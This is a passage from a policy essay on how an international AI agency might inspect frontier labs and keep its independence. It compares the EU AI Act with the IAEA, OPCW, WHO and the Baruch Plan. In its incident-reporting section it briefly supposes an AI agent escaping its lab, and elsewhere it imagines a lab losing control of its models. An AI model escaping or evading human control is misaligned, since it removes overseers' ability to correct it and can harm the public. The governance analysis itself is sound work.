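A model's weights may have cost billions of dollars to produce, and a thief can copy them in hours. The EU has given its evaluators the right to request weights, but an American company that suspects those evaluators of theft can at least sue in the EU courts in Luxembourg, and the EU is not the United States' main military rival.

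Hatz's review covers a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The study found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Simpler technologies needed less of both, but AI evaluation looks much more like the complex ones.

One could reply that the secrets are not very safe now. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Companies at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, though not the most capable states. If China's intelligence services can already steal the model weights, a few carefully watched inspectors add little risk. But this argument gets weaker as companies improve their security, and a government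 that has just paid for those improvements will be reluctant to give inspectors access.

The agency could reduce the risk by testing models on the company's premises and leaving the weights there. Scher and colleagues' draft only partly follows this approach. Staff get supervised access to training data, with a log of what they open, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. But the technical body can ask for copies of a monitored model both during training and once it is finished, so the weights could still leave the company.

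Inspectors could also remember valuable methods from the code they read. The draft requires laboratories to submit all their training code before larger runs, and a good engineer could learn such a method from a few pages. This risk is smaller under the draft because laboratories could use only approved methods for those runs and states would restrict research into new ones. If an agency let the race continue, its inspectors would be visiting laboratories whose new methods were their most valuable assets.

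Inspectors can run most safety tests without the code, by giving the model tasks and watching what it does. The need to protect secrets is therefore a strong objection to unlimited access but a much weaker one to testing a finished model in a room the company controls.

#### Staying after a defeat

EU governments rarely leave the EU when they lose a vote, because membership brings them many other benefits. Even so, Moravcsik observes that the Council usually looks for a compromise when it could vote, because an outvoted government causes more trouble than one that merely failed to get what it wanted. Each government also knows that it may be outvoted next.

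The United States and China would have less reason to stay in an AI agency than member states have to stay in the EU. The agency would offer no single market or regional funds, and each country could keep developing AI at home after leaving. Membership could bring access to chips, as under Belfield's plan. But the United States has too much influence over the chip supply to fear losing access, and China is trying to become less dependent on foreign chips.

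A treaty could require states to give a year's notice before withdrawing and to accept inspections during that year. This would give other members time to respond, and a state that suddenly gave notice would attract attention. But these rules would not make a great power obey an order that it considered a threat to its security.

Knowing that the United States or China could leave the agency, the staff might treat American and Chinese laboratories gently and be stricter with those in Canada or the United Arab Emirates. This would be hard to detect, since it would mostly consist of not requesting inspections and leaving things out of reports. The Commission faces some of the same pressure, but France cannot end the Commission's authority over Mistral without leaving the EU.

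The risk again depends on what the staff can do. A government may complain about a critical report and remain a member, but it is much more likely to leave if the staff order its leading laboratory to shut down.

### What the AI Act leaves to national governments

The EU's members never had to agree on military and national security uses of AI, the subject on which rival states would disagree most. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves members' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company does the work.

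Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the EU's reasons for excluding military AI from the AI Act. The treaties reserve national security to the member states, and military operations come under public international law, which the recital describes as the more appropriate framework for military AI. The EU thus left military AI to the kind of law that an international AI agency would have to be based on.

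The exclusion was deliberate and somewhat contentious. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that governments could escape EU law on national security grounds only for purely governmental activities, and that EU law could still apply when they imposed duties on private companies. Member states then wrote a broader exception into the AI Act that covers companies too. The article argues that this conflicts with the Court's rulings, so judges may yet narrow the exception.

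The word "exclusively" also limits the exception. If a company sells the same system to an army and a police force, the Act applies. The Act also covers a general-purpose model that the public can buy, even if soldiers use it too. But the boundary between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw. Verfassungsblog notes that the Court's definitions of the two overlap, and that terrorism and cyberattacks can come under both.

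Within the EU this leaves a manageable gap. The French government does not need to inspect the German army's AI to feel safe, because the two countries are allies. The United States and China, however, want to know about each other's military AI. They are also likely to use the same models for civilian and military work. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

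If an international agency copied the military exemption in Article 2(3), a laboratory could do its riskiest training under a defence contract and keep inspectors out. The exemption would even encourage laboratories to move commercial work into secret military projects, where the rules would not apply. Someone would also have to decide which work was really military. In the EU, the Commission and national authorities decide first, and the Court can correct them. In an agency of rival states, each government would probably decide for itself.

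Removing the exception would mean letting foreigners into military data centres, which neither power wants. Negotiators could try to avoid the question of purpose by regulating the hardware. Scher and colleagues' draft requires states to declare every cluster of AI chips larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, whatever its use. Inspectors could then check how much training took place without judging whether its purpose was civilian or military. But they would still have to enter the data centre, and a government with a secret military programme would still have a reason to hide it.

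The Council of Europe's AI treaty has a national security exception as well, according to Verfassungsblog, and Trager and colleagues' certification plan leaves out AI built under a state's direct military authority. Experience with civilian AI therefore provides very little evidence about whether an independent secretariat could supervise the models that worry rival governments most. The Commission has stayed independent through many disputes over cartels and mergers, but its independence has never been tested by an inspection of a nuclear power's military computers.

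### A council of two

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China control rather than asking them to trust independent staff. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of these two countries, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of a technical body for four years, renewable once. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can also veto any decision of the technical body.

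| | EU AI Act, for models | IAEA | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the main decisions | The Commission | A board of states | The United States and China, by consensus |
| What the technical staff do | Investigate and prepare the Commission's decisions | Inspect and report to the board | Run the system, subject to either power's veto |
| What one great power can block | No member state can block a case | Nothing alone on the board, but a permanent member can veto action by the Security Council | Any decision |
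| What other states can do | Advise, and vote on general procedures | Vote when they have a seat on the board | Join discussions when invited |

The draft is much stricter than the AI Act. It bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

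Its vetoes favour caution in some cases but not in others. Either power can stop a laboratory from starting one of these medium-sized runs. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both powers approve it, so either power can bring back the looser rule by withholding approval. The technical body can also order a pause in a run that shows worrying behaviour, but since each power can veto the body's decisions, the country whose laboratory had to stop could presumably lift the pause.

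Short-notice inspections might have a similar weakness. Under the draft, the council approves them. If approval requires consensus, the accused power could refuse an inspection of its own facilities, which no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can do.

A council of two would still avoid several problems of a Commission-like secretariat. Neither power could be outvoted, so neither would leave over a lost vote. Either could stop a staff mistake at once, and there would be little point in capturing staff whom the other side could overrule. But the technical body could not act for long against a determined American or Chinese government.

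On Majone's theory, that is the wrong moment to give the decision back to governments. They delegate because they expect to be tempted to break their promises later, and under the draft a tempted government could use its veto. Scher and colleagues instead rely on the United States and China to keep the promise credible by verifying each other's behaviour with their own inspectors and intelligence services. The technical body would also share information about declared training runs with both. If one cheated, the other would hope to detect it independently and respond.

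That makes sense for two countries with satellites, large intelligence services and many AI experts. Kenya and Singapore have no comparable means of checking what happens in a Chinese or American data centre. Under the draft, they would have to accept the rules and largely take the two powers' word that both were following them. Independent staff who could publish their findings without permission would be far more useful to them than to either council member.

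## What happened when rival powers shared a secretariat

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about independent international staff in 1946, when the United Nations was less than a year old. Since then, rival powers have shared several secretariats that deal with dangerous technologies or emergencies. Some kept working after they published findings that a permanent member of the Security Council disliked. Others lost their leader, their access or their largest donor.

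### The Baruch Plan

In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium ore. It would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, because Baruch wanted its staff to know more about the subject than any government did. Ownership would also make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, inspectors who found one run by anyone else would not have to work out what it was for.

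Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties for five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), this automatic punishment went much further than the American government report on which he based the plan. It also conflicted with the UN Charter, which lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto sanctions. Baruch asked them to give up the veto for atomic violations. He thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

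The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its existing ones only once the system was working. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to an agency in which it expected the United States and its allies to win most votes.

The commission approved a report based on the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) lists the three main objections of the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko: that the report did not place the control system under the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to a revision of the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first. The Australians complained that he was taking the talks back to where they had stood in June.

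Gromyko explained his position at more length the following February, in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947). He agreed that violators should be punished, but by the Council and under its usual rules, including the veto. He argued that dropping the veto would mean assuming from the outset that the great powers were the most likely violators. But he said the inspection body could follow its own rules and make some decisions by majority. The Soviet Union was therefore willing, at least officially, to be outvoted on an inspection but not on a punishment. Later agencies divided the work in much the same way.

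It is hard to know how seriously to take the offer. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center article by the historian David Holloway, draws on Stalin's papers. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. A few weeks later, after the Americans had attacked the lack of international inspection, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding it on a permanent basis, and Stalin agreed. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

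Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the agency's rules were, so a plan that kept the veto would probably have failed too. The Soviet refusal is therefore weaker evidence against sanctions without a veto than the public debate suggests. American policy also contributed to the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz reviews, found that secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring eroded the early support for international control.

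OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. It formally ended on 22 June 1948, when nine members of the Security Council voted for a resolution on the majority's proposals and the Soviet Union vetoed it, according to the US State Department. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 14 months later.

### A secretary-general with three heads

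The next dispute was about a secretariat that already existed. In July 1960 the Security Council sent a peacekeeping force to the Congo, which had just become independent from Belgium and was falling apart. The Council left much of the detail to the UN's secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden. In September the Congolese president dismissed the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, whom the Soviet Union supported. To keep order, UN officials closed the airports and the capital's radio station, which hurt Lumumba more than his opponents.

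On 23 September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked the General Assembly to abolish Hammarskjöld's post. Khrushchev (1960), in *Speech by Mr. Khrushchev, Chairman of the Council of Ministers*, objected that a single person interpreted and carried out the decisions of the Council and the Assembly, and accused Hammarskjöld of siding with the colonial powers. He proposed replacing Hammarskjöld with an executive of one Westerner, one communist and one neutralist, as Time's *The Bad Loser* reported. All three would have had to agree, according to Time's *The Three Horses*. The Soviet Union could already veto the Council's decisions, and the plan would have let it veto each step in carrying them out. The proposal became known as the troika, after the Russian carriage or sledge drawn by three horses.

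Khrushchev thought no official could be impartial between the blocs. He told an American journalist that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". In his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961) quoted this remark and answered that an international official may well have personal sympathies but can still follow the law and respect the truth, as a judge does.

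That answer works when there is enough law to follow. In the Congo there was too little, because the Council's members had agreed on a vague mandate and then disagreed about what it meant. Any decision about the airports would have helped one side. Khrushchev's complaint is therefore a serious argument for giving staff precise instructions, but a poor one for the troika, because three officials who each represented a bloc would have been less impartial than Hammarskjöld and usually unable to act.

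The plan failed partly because the Charter provides for one secretary-general. Two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members, would have had to ratify an amendment, so the United States, Britain or France could have blocked it alone. Khrushchev also lacked support among the newly independent countries he was courting, because a secretary-general who could act was more useful to small countries than a deadlocked group of three. Three days before his speech, the Assembly had backed Hammarskjöld's work in the Congo by 70 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.

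Hammarskjöld also rejected two milder versions in July 1961, an equal division of all posts among the three blocs and a neutralist proposal for three deputies, according to Papers Past's *Plans For Changed U.N. Administration*. His death in a plane crash that September gave the Soviet Union some real leverage, because it could veto any successor.

The Soviet Union used that leverage to bargain. By October its delegation was offering to accept one temporary head with three deputies who had no veto, according to *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*, a press report of the time held by Papers Past. The United States would accept five assistants but not a duty to consult them on every issue, which Time called "a vestigial veto". Gromyko, by now foreign minister, said his government would drop the troika if the new secretary-general came from a non-Western country. On 3 November the UN Security Council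 (1961) unanimously recommended U Thant of Burma, who had attacked the troika as a device to weaken the UN.

The United Nations' *U Thant* describes how little the Soviet Union got in return. Thant named eight "principal advisers", from the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Nigeria and the United Arab Republic. He chose them himself after consulting governments, met them about once a month, and let the practice lapse within a year. In 1962 the Soviet government gave him a list of 80 posts it wanted for its citizens. When Thant's second term came up in 1966, the Soviet government asked for a new advisory board that would again include a Soviet official, but he was reappointed with full control over his senior staff.

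The permanent members thus kept one veto over the UN's staff, on the choice of secretary-general. Once in office, the secretary-general does not need their unanimous consent for each decision. A veto over the appointment is a more workable protection for a great power than a share in every decision, though it encourages the powers to pick somebody cautious. Thant appealed to the Soviet Union partly because it expected him to be more cautious than Hammarskjöld.

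### Inspectors and governors in the nuclear agency

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has none of the ownership rights that Baruch wanted. Its staff report to the Board of Governors, which judges their findings. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the Board's 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with a balance among regions. To be appointed, the director general needs a two-thirds majority on the Board and the full membership's approval.

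A simple majority of the Board can find that a state has broken its obligations and report it to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action. Two cases show how much depends on that last step:

- **Iran.** An opposition group exposed secret nuclear facilities in 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and in February 2006 it voted by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China voted in favour, and that December the Council unanimously imposed sanctions.
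- **Syria.** In June 2011 the Board reported Syria for building a secret reactor, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Council did nothing.

The agency's staff have also contradicted the United States. In March 2003 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. In 2005 it tried to deny ElBaradei a third term but found hardly any support, and the Board reappointed him by consensus. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal it had made with Iran and five other powers in 2015. Inspectors continued for some time to report that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, which again displeased American officials.

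On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had not explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Nineteen governors voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and eleven abstained. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council, though the resolution raised the possibility.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel had planned its campaign long before, so it would be wrong to blame the vote for the war. But Iranian officials accused the current director general, Rafael Grossi, of helping to justify the war with his report. Grossi replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. On 2 July Iran's president put into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and its inspectors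 left the country within days.

Some inspectors returned in late August, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board voted by 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information and access without delay, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. By then inspectors had visited some undamaged facilities but none of the three bombed sites. They could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs if Iran enriched it further.

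Meanwhile the Security Council had a way to restore sanctions on Iran that no permanent member could veto. The 2015 deal had lifted UN sanctions but included a "snapback", under which they would return thirty days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could use its veto only to end the relief. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. In September a resolution to continue the relief got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions, and the sanctions returned. Russia and China had accepted this rule in 2015, when it applied to only one country and neither of them was a likely target. Ten years later they called the snapback invalid and refused to recognise its result, and nobody could make them carry out the sanctions.

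The IAEA has a serious weakness as a precedent for an agency meant to inspect American and Chinese laboratories. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections only voluntarily, at civilian sites they have offered. The IAEA's Board has judged Iran, Syria and North Korea, but it has never had to judge a permanent member of the Security Council.

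### A dismissal at the chemical weapons agency

The OPCW is a closer precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no state the right to keep such weapons, so the United States and Russia both had to declare their stocks and destroy them under international inspection. Inspectors confirmed that Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The two rivals let the same secretariat into some of their most sensitive military sites for more than twenty years, at least for routine checks.

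Members unanimously gave the agency's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a second term in 2000. In early 2002 the US government demanded that he resign, accusing him of mismanagement and confrontational conduct. Bustani had been trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have allowed his inspectors in, and he believed the Americans wanted him out because they feared this would undermine their case for war.

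The United States asked the agency's Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in Bustani and did not get the majority it needed. It then called a special session of all the members and told them that its dues, 22% of the budget, were at risk. On 22 April 2002 the members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Russia, China and Brazil were among the seven who voted against.

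Only about a third of the agency's 145 members had voted to remove him. That was enough because the rule required two thirds of those voting, and abstentions did not count. If it had required two thirds of all members, the United States would have needed 97 votes, about twice as many as it got. A government under American pressure could avoid trouble by abstaining, but each abstention made the dismissal easier.

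Bustani took his case to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 it set the dismissal aside. It held that governments could not dismiss such an official entirely at their own discretion, because international officials need protection from such dismissals to remain independent. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros in damages, but did not restore him to his post. By then his successor had been in office for a year and the United States had invaded Iraq. The ruling left later directors with a useful precedent.

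ElBaradei survived American opposition three years later, although he had done more to annoy Washington than Bustani had. The timing probably helped him, because by 2005 it was clear that he had been right about Iraq, and few governments wanted to punish him for it. His position also did not depend on a special session called to remove him. The different outcomes are still troubling because the two directors were in such similar positions, and a secretariat cannot count on being publicly proved right before a vote.

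### Naming those responsible for chemical attacks

The OPCW got its strongest investigative power because Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council. In 2015 the Council unanimously set up a joint UN-OPCW team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team held the Syrian government responsible for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the findings against the government. In October and November 2017 it vetoed three attempts to renew the team's mandate, and the team closed.

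OPCW inspectors could still establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. In June 2018 Britain and its allies called a special session of all the agency's members, where Russia has one vote and no veto. The members voted 82 to 24, with 71 votes needed, to let the staff name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia argued that this took over powers belonging to the Security Council. In November Russia and China proposed an expert review of the decision, but the members rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30.

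The new team published its first findings in April 2020 and blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the organisation's Executive Council. It continued to call the team illegitimate but did not leave the organisation.

Two things limit what an AI agency could learn from this. First, the team only identifies who was responsible, and governments then decide how to respond, so its power falls short of the Commission's power to fine. Second, the country it named was Syria, which is not a permanent member of the Security Council. When somebody used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, OPCW staff confirmed which chemical it was but did not say who had used it. Britain relied on its own evidence to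 blame Russia. The OPCW's members have not yet had to decide how to respond to a report from their own staff that blames a permanent member.

### Global health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the rule most like the EU's. Under the International Health Regulations, which its members adopted in 2005, the director-general decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", but must first consult a committee of independent experts and hear from the affected country. Other governments have no vote. In the EU, the scientific panel and the AI Board likewise advise the Commission, which makes the decision.

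Governments agreed to this after the SARS epidemic of 2003. China had concealed the disease's early spread, and the director-general at the time, Gro Harlem Brundtland, issued travel warnings without any clear authority to do so. Governments found the warnings useful enough to write a stronger version of her role into law, but they kept the consequences of a declaration mild. It lets the director-general issue recommendations on matters such as travel and vaccination, which governments may ignore and often do.

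The rule was tested in 2022, when mpox began to spread in countries where it had been rare. On 23 June the committee advised against declaring an emergency. It met again on 21 July and was still divided, with nine members against and six in favour. Two days later the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway, the first time a director-general had done so without the committee's support. By then more than 16,000 people in 75 countries and territories had caught the disease.

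A rule requiring consensus among governments, or even a majority vote of the experts, would have prevented the mpox declaration that day. But no great power resisted the declaration, and the United States declared its own national emergency less than two weeks later. The case is therefore good evidence that one official can make a contested decision quickly and that members will accept it, but it provides very little evidence about what happens when a great power objects.

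Covid-19 was a harder test. The committee was evenly split on 22 and 23 January 2020, when nearly all known cases were in China, and this time Tedros waited. He travelled to Beijing, praised the Chinese response, and declared an emergency on 30 January. In 2021 an independent panel requested by WHO's members concluded that he could have declared one a week earlier. His defenders argue that he needed China's cooperation to get any information. That may be true, but a secretariat that depends on a powerful member's cooperation also comes to treat that member gently.

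The United States gave notice in July 2020 that it would leave WHO. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021, but President Trump gave notice again when he returned to office in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect a year later, with American dues unpaid. The government's reasons included WHO's handling of Covid-19, the size of American payments compared with China's, and a failure to show independence from the political influence of member states, which is close to Khrushchev's complaint about Hammarskjöld.

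WHO had already cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to 4.2 billion dollars. The remaining members let the director-general keep the power to declare emergencies. They had recently extended that power with an amendment that added a higher level of alert for pandemics. The amendment took effect in September 2025, two months after the United States rejected it.

### Finding facts and imposing sanctions

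The cases only partly support the idea that secretariats survive when they find facts and fail when they impose sanctions. Gromyko's position in 1947 fits this pattern, and so does the difference between the OPCW's team for Syria and the proposed atomic authority, which was never created.

| What the staff did | No lasting damage to their position | Lost their head, access or a major member |
|---|---|---|
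| Reported facts | ElBaradei on Iraq, the OPCW on Syria | The IAEA in Iran |
| Used their own judgement about what to do | The UN secretary-general's office after 1961, WHO on mpox | Bustani on Iraq, WHO after Covid-19 |
| Imposed sanctions | No case | No case |

The bottom row is empty because these governments never gave their shared staff the power to punish a state. The authority Baruch proposed would have been part of a system with automatic penalties, but the Soviet Union blocked its creation. The snapback on Iran required no staff decision, and two permanent members refused to recognise it. Rivals would probably resist a secretariat that could punish them, but this is a forecast. The record contains no secretariat that imposed sanctions on a great power and then collapsed.

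Bustani's removal fits the pattern least well. He had punished nobody, and his inspectors had not entered Iraq. If his account is right, the United States removed him because of what they might have found there. Fact-finding is therefore fairly safe when the facts concern a small country or when a great power can accept them, but it becomes dangerous when the facts stand in the way of something a great power has already decided to do. An inspector about to report that a leading American or Chinese laboratory had lost control of its models could face the same danger.

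WHO also fits the pattern poorly, since its emergency declarations carry no penalties and it still lost its largest contributor, the United States. But the United States had many reasons for leaving besides WHO's power to declare emergencies, so this is weaker evidence against the pattern than Bustani's case.

Another problem is that the record covers almost only agencies that rival powers agreed to create, and they would not have agreed to one that seemed likely to hurt them. Fact-finding secretariats may have survived because reporting facts is a sound basis for an agency, or because great powers made sure beforehand that the facts would mostly be about other countries. These cases don't show which explanation is right. Agencies that the powers refused to create usually left only some drafts and speeches to study, though the Baruch Plan left unusually many.

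Governments sometimes refuse even a body that would only find facts, as happened with biological weapons. The convention that bans them has no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union secretly ran a weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme. In the 1990s the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and an organisation to run them. The organisation would have left any punishment to governments, as the IAEA does. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. One reason for the rejection was the fear that inspectors would learn the secrets of American biotechnology companies, and AI laboratories have at least as much to hide.

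## The parts an international agency could adopt

A treaty could keep much of the AI Act without its fines. Companies would notify an international AI agency of their largest models, report accidents and answer its questions, and independent scientists could warn it of dangers. In the EU, the Commission can fine companies that fail to comply. Without that power, the agency would have to give companies and governments other reasons to take part.

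### Notice of large training runs

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will.

Companies can usually tell in advance whether a model will pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. As a rough rule, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A company using 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their top speed would pass the threshold after about 18 days, and would have had to book the chips long before.

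If a provider keeps quiet, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company.

An agency could instead have each government collect the notices and pass them on. The IAEA has relied on a similar arrangement since the 1990s, asking states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. Iran stopped applying this rule in 2007, and the IAEA could do little except object. An AI agency could compare the notices with records of chip purchases and electricity use, which are hard to hide on this scale. These records would show that a data centre was large enough for a big training run, but not what it was being used for.

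The idea would not be new to American companies, because California's law on frontier AI has a threshold of 10^26 operations and, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out, counts the computing power used to retrain a model. China would probably resist more, because each notice would reveal how much computing power a Chinese company had obtained despite American export controls, and Washington could use that information to tighten them. The agency might reduce this problem by recording only that a model had crossed the threshold, not the exact figure or the location of the chips.

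### An alarm that scientists can raise

The EU's scientific panel can issue a qualified alert about a concrete risk. Article 90 (European Commission online edition) also allows one if the panel suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, even if its provider has not notified anyone.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. A majority of the panel's members, currently 31 of 60, must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, test the model or ask for a remedy, and it must inform the AI Board before it acts. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first, so a reluctant Office could take much longer.

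The panel needs the support of only a third of its members, or 20, to ask the Commission to request information from a company for the panel's own work. The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, only the panel member in charge of the task and up to two colleagues may see the company's answer.

A treaty could copy nearly all of this alert procedure. Only the last step, in which the AI Office can use the Commission's powers to act on an alert, depends on the EU's legal order. In place of those powers, the treaty could require the agency's staff to question the company and its government within two weeks, unless a majority of members voted to stop them. It should also require the staff to give reasons for closing an alert, which would make it harder for a great power to pressure them into dropping one.

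Choosing the scientists would be harder. The European Commission appoints the EU's panel and can dismiss members who break its rules on independence or confidentiality. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four fifths must be citizens of an EU country, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Of the 60 experts the Commission lists, 11 come from elsewhere, including two Americans and one Chinese citizen.

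If an agency limited each country to three experts, neither the United States nor China could block an alert through its own citizens' votes. Either government could still put pressure on its experts. A Chinese scientist who voted for an alert about a Chinese laboratory might lose a job or funding at home, so the panel would need a secret ballot. The American government would probably resist alerts the most, since more of them would concern American companies than any other country's.

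### A code that companies sign

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are fairly broad, and Article 56 provides for a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the current code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, but one that does not sign has to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

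Companies sign the code of practice partly because the Act applies to them whether or not they sign. If the drafting had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself. An international code with no law behind it would be more like the safety commitments that 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Some of those companies missed the deadline for publishing their safety plans, and nobody could penalise them.

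An agency's members could make the code more attractive by accepting it as proof that a company meets their national rules. A company selling in twenty countries could then prepare one set of documents instead of twenty. Governments could also buy AI for public services only from companies that had signed. These incentives depend on members having AI rules or large purchasing budgets, so they would work better if Japan and Britain joined the agency than if only small countries did.

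Meta's refusal suggests that some companies would stay out anyway. The American government might also see the code as a way of spreading the AI Act. Starting from the text that OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted could save years of drafting, but it would make that suspicion harder to dispel.

### Incident reports

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incident. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice adds deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

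The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death or damage to property. A company that catches an escaped AI agent before it damages anything may therefore not have to report the escape, even though other laboratories could learn from it before anyone is hurt.

Aviation has a better system for reporting incidents. American pilots can report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. They can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake if they report it promptly. NASA runs the scheme because pilots did not trust the aviation regulator, which could punish them. An AI agency without the power to fine might get franker reports than the Commission does, at least about accidents that nobody else has noticed.

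Many of the leading AI laboratories already have to report incidents to some authority, and a treaty could require governments to share those reports. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required reports of incidents with general-purpose AI in July 2025. California has since required the largest developers to report them too. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, describes a proposal by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory that would keep a database of incidents in a standard format and a register of the most important AI systems.

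China would be reluctant to share reports that embarrassed a state-backed company. In the United States, California collects the reports, but the federal government controls foreign relations and would have to agree to a regular exchange with an international agency.

### Secrets and shared work among regulators

Article 78 requires everyone who handles company information under the AI Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may ask only for what they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. If EU officials leak a secret, the company can sue the EU for damages in the EU courts in Luxembourg.

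An international organisation would normally be immune from such a lawsuit. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial substitute through detailed rules on confidential information and a commission to settle disputes about leaks. The OPCW's director-general can also lift the immunity of a staff member who breaks the rules, but the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. AI companies would probably demand more, such as insurance paid for by the members, although no realistic policy would cover the loss of a frontier model's weights.

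Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate protection. It does not mention international organisations. The EU could therefore exchange information with countries such as Britain or Japan without amending the Act, but it might need an amendment to send the same information to an international agency.

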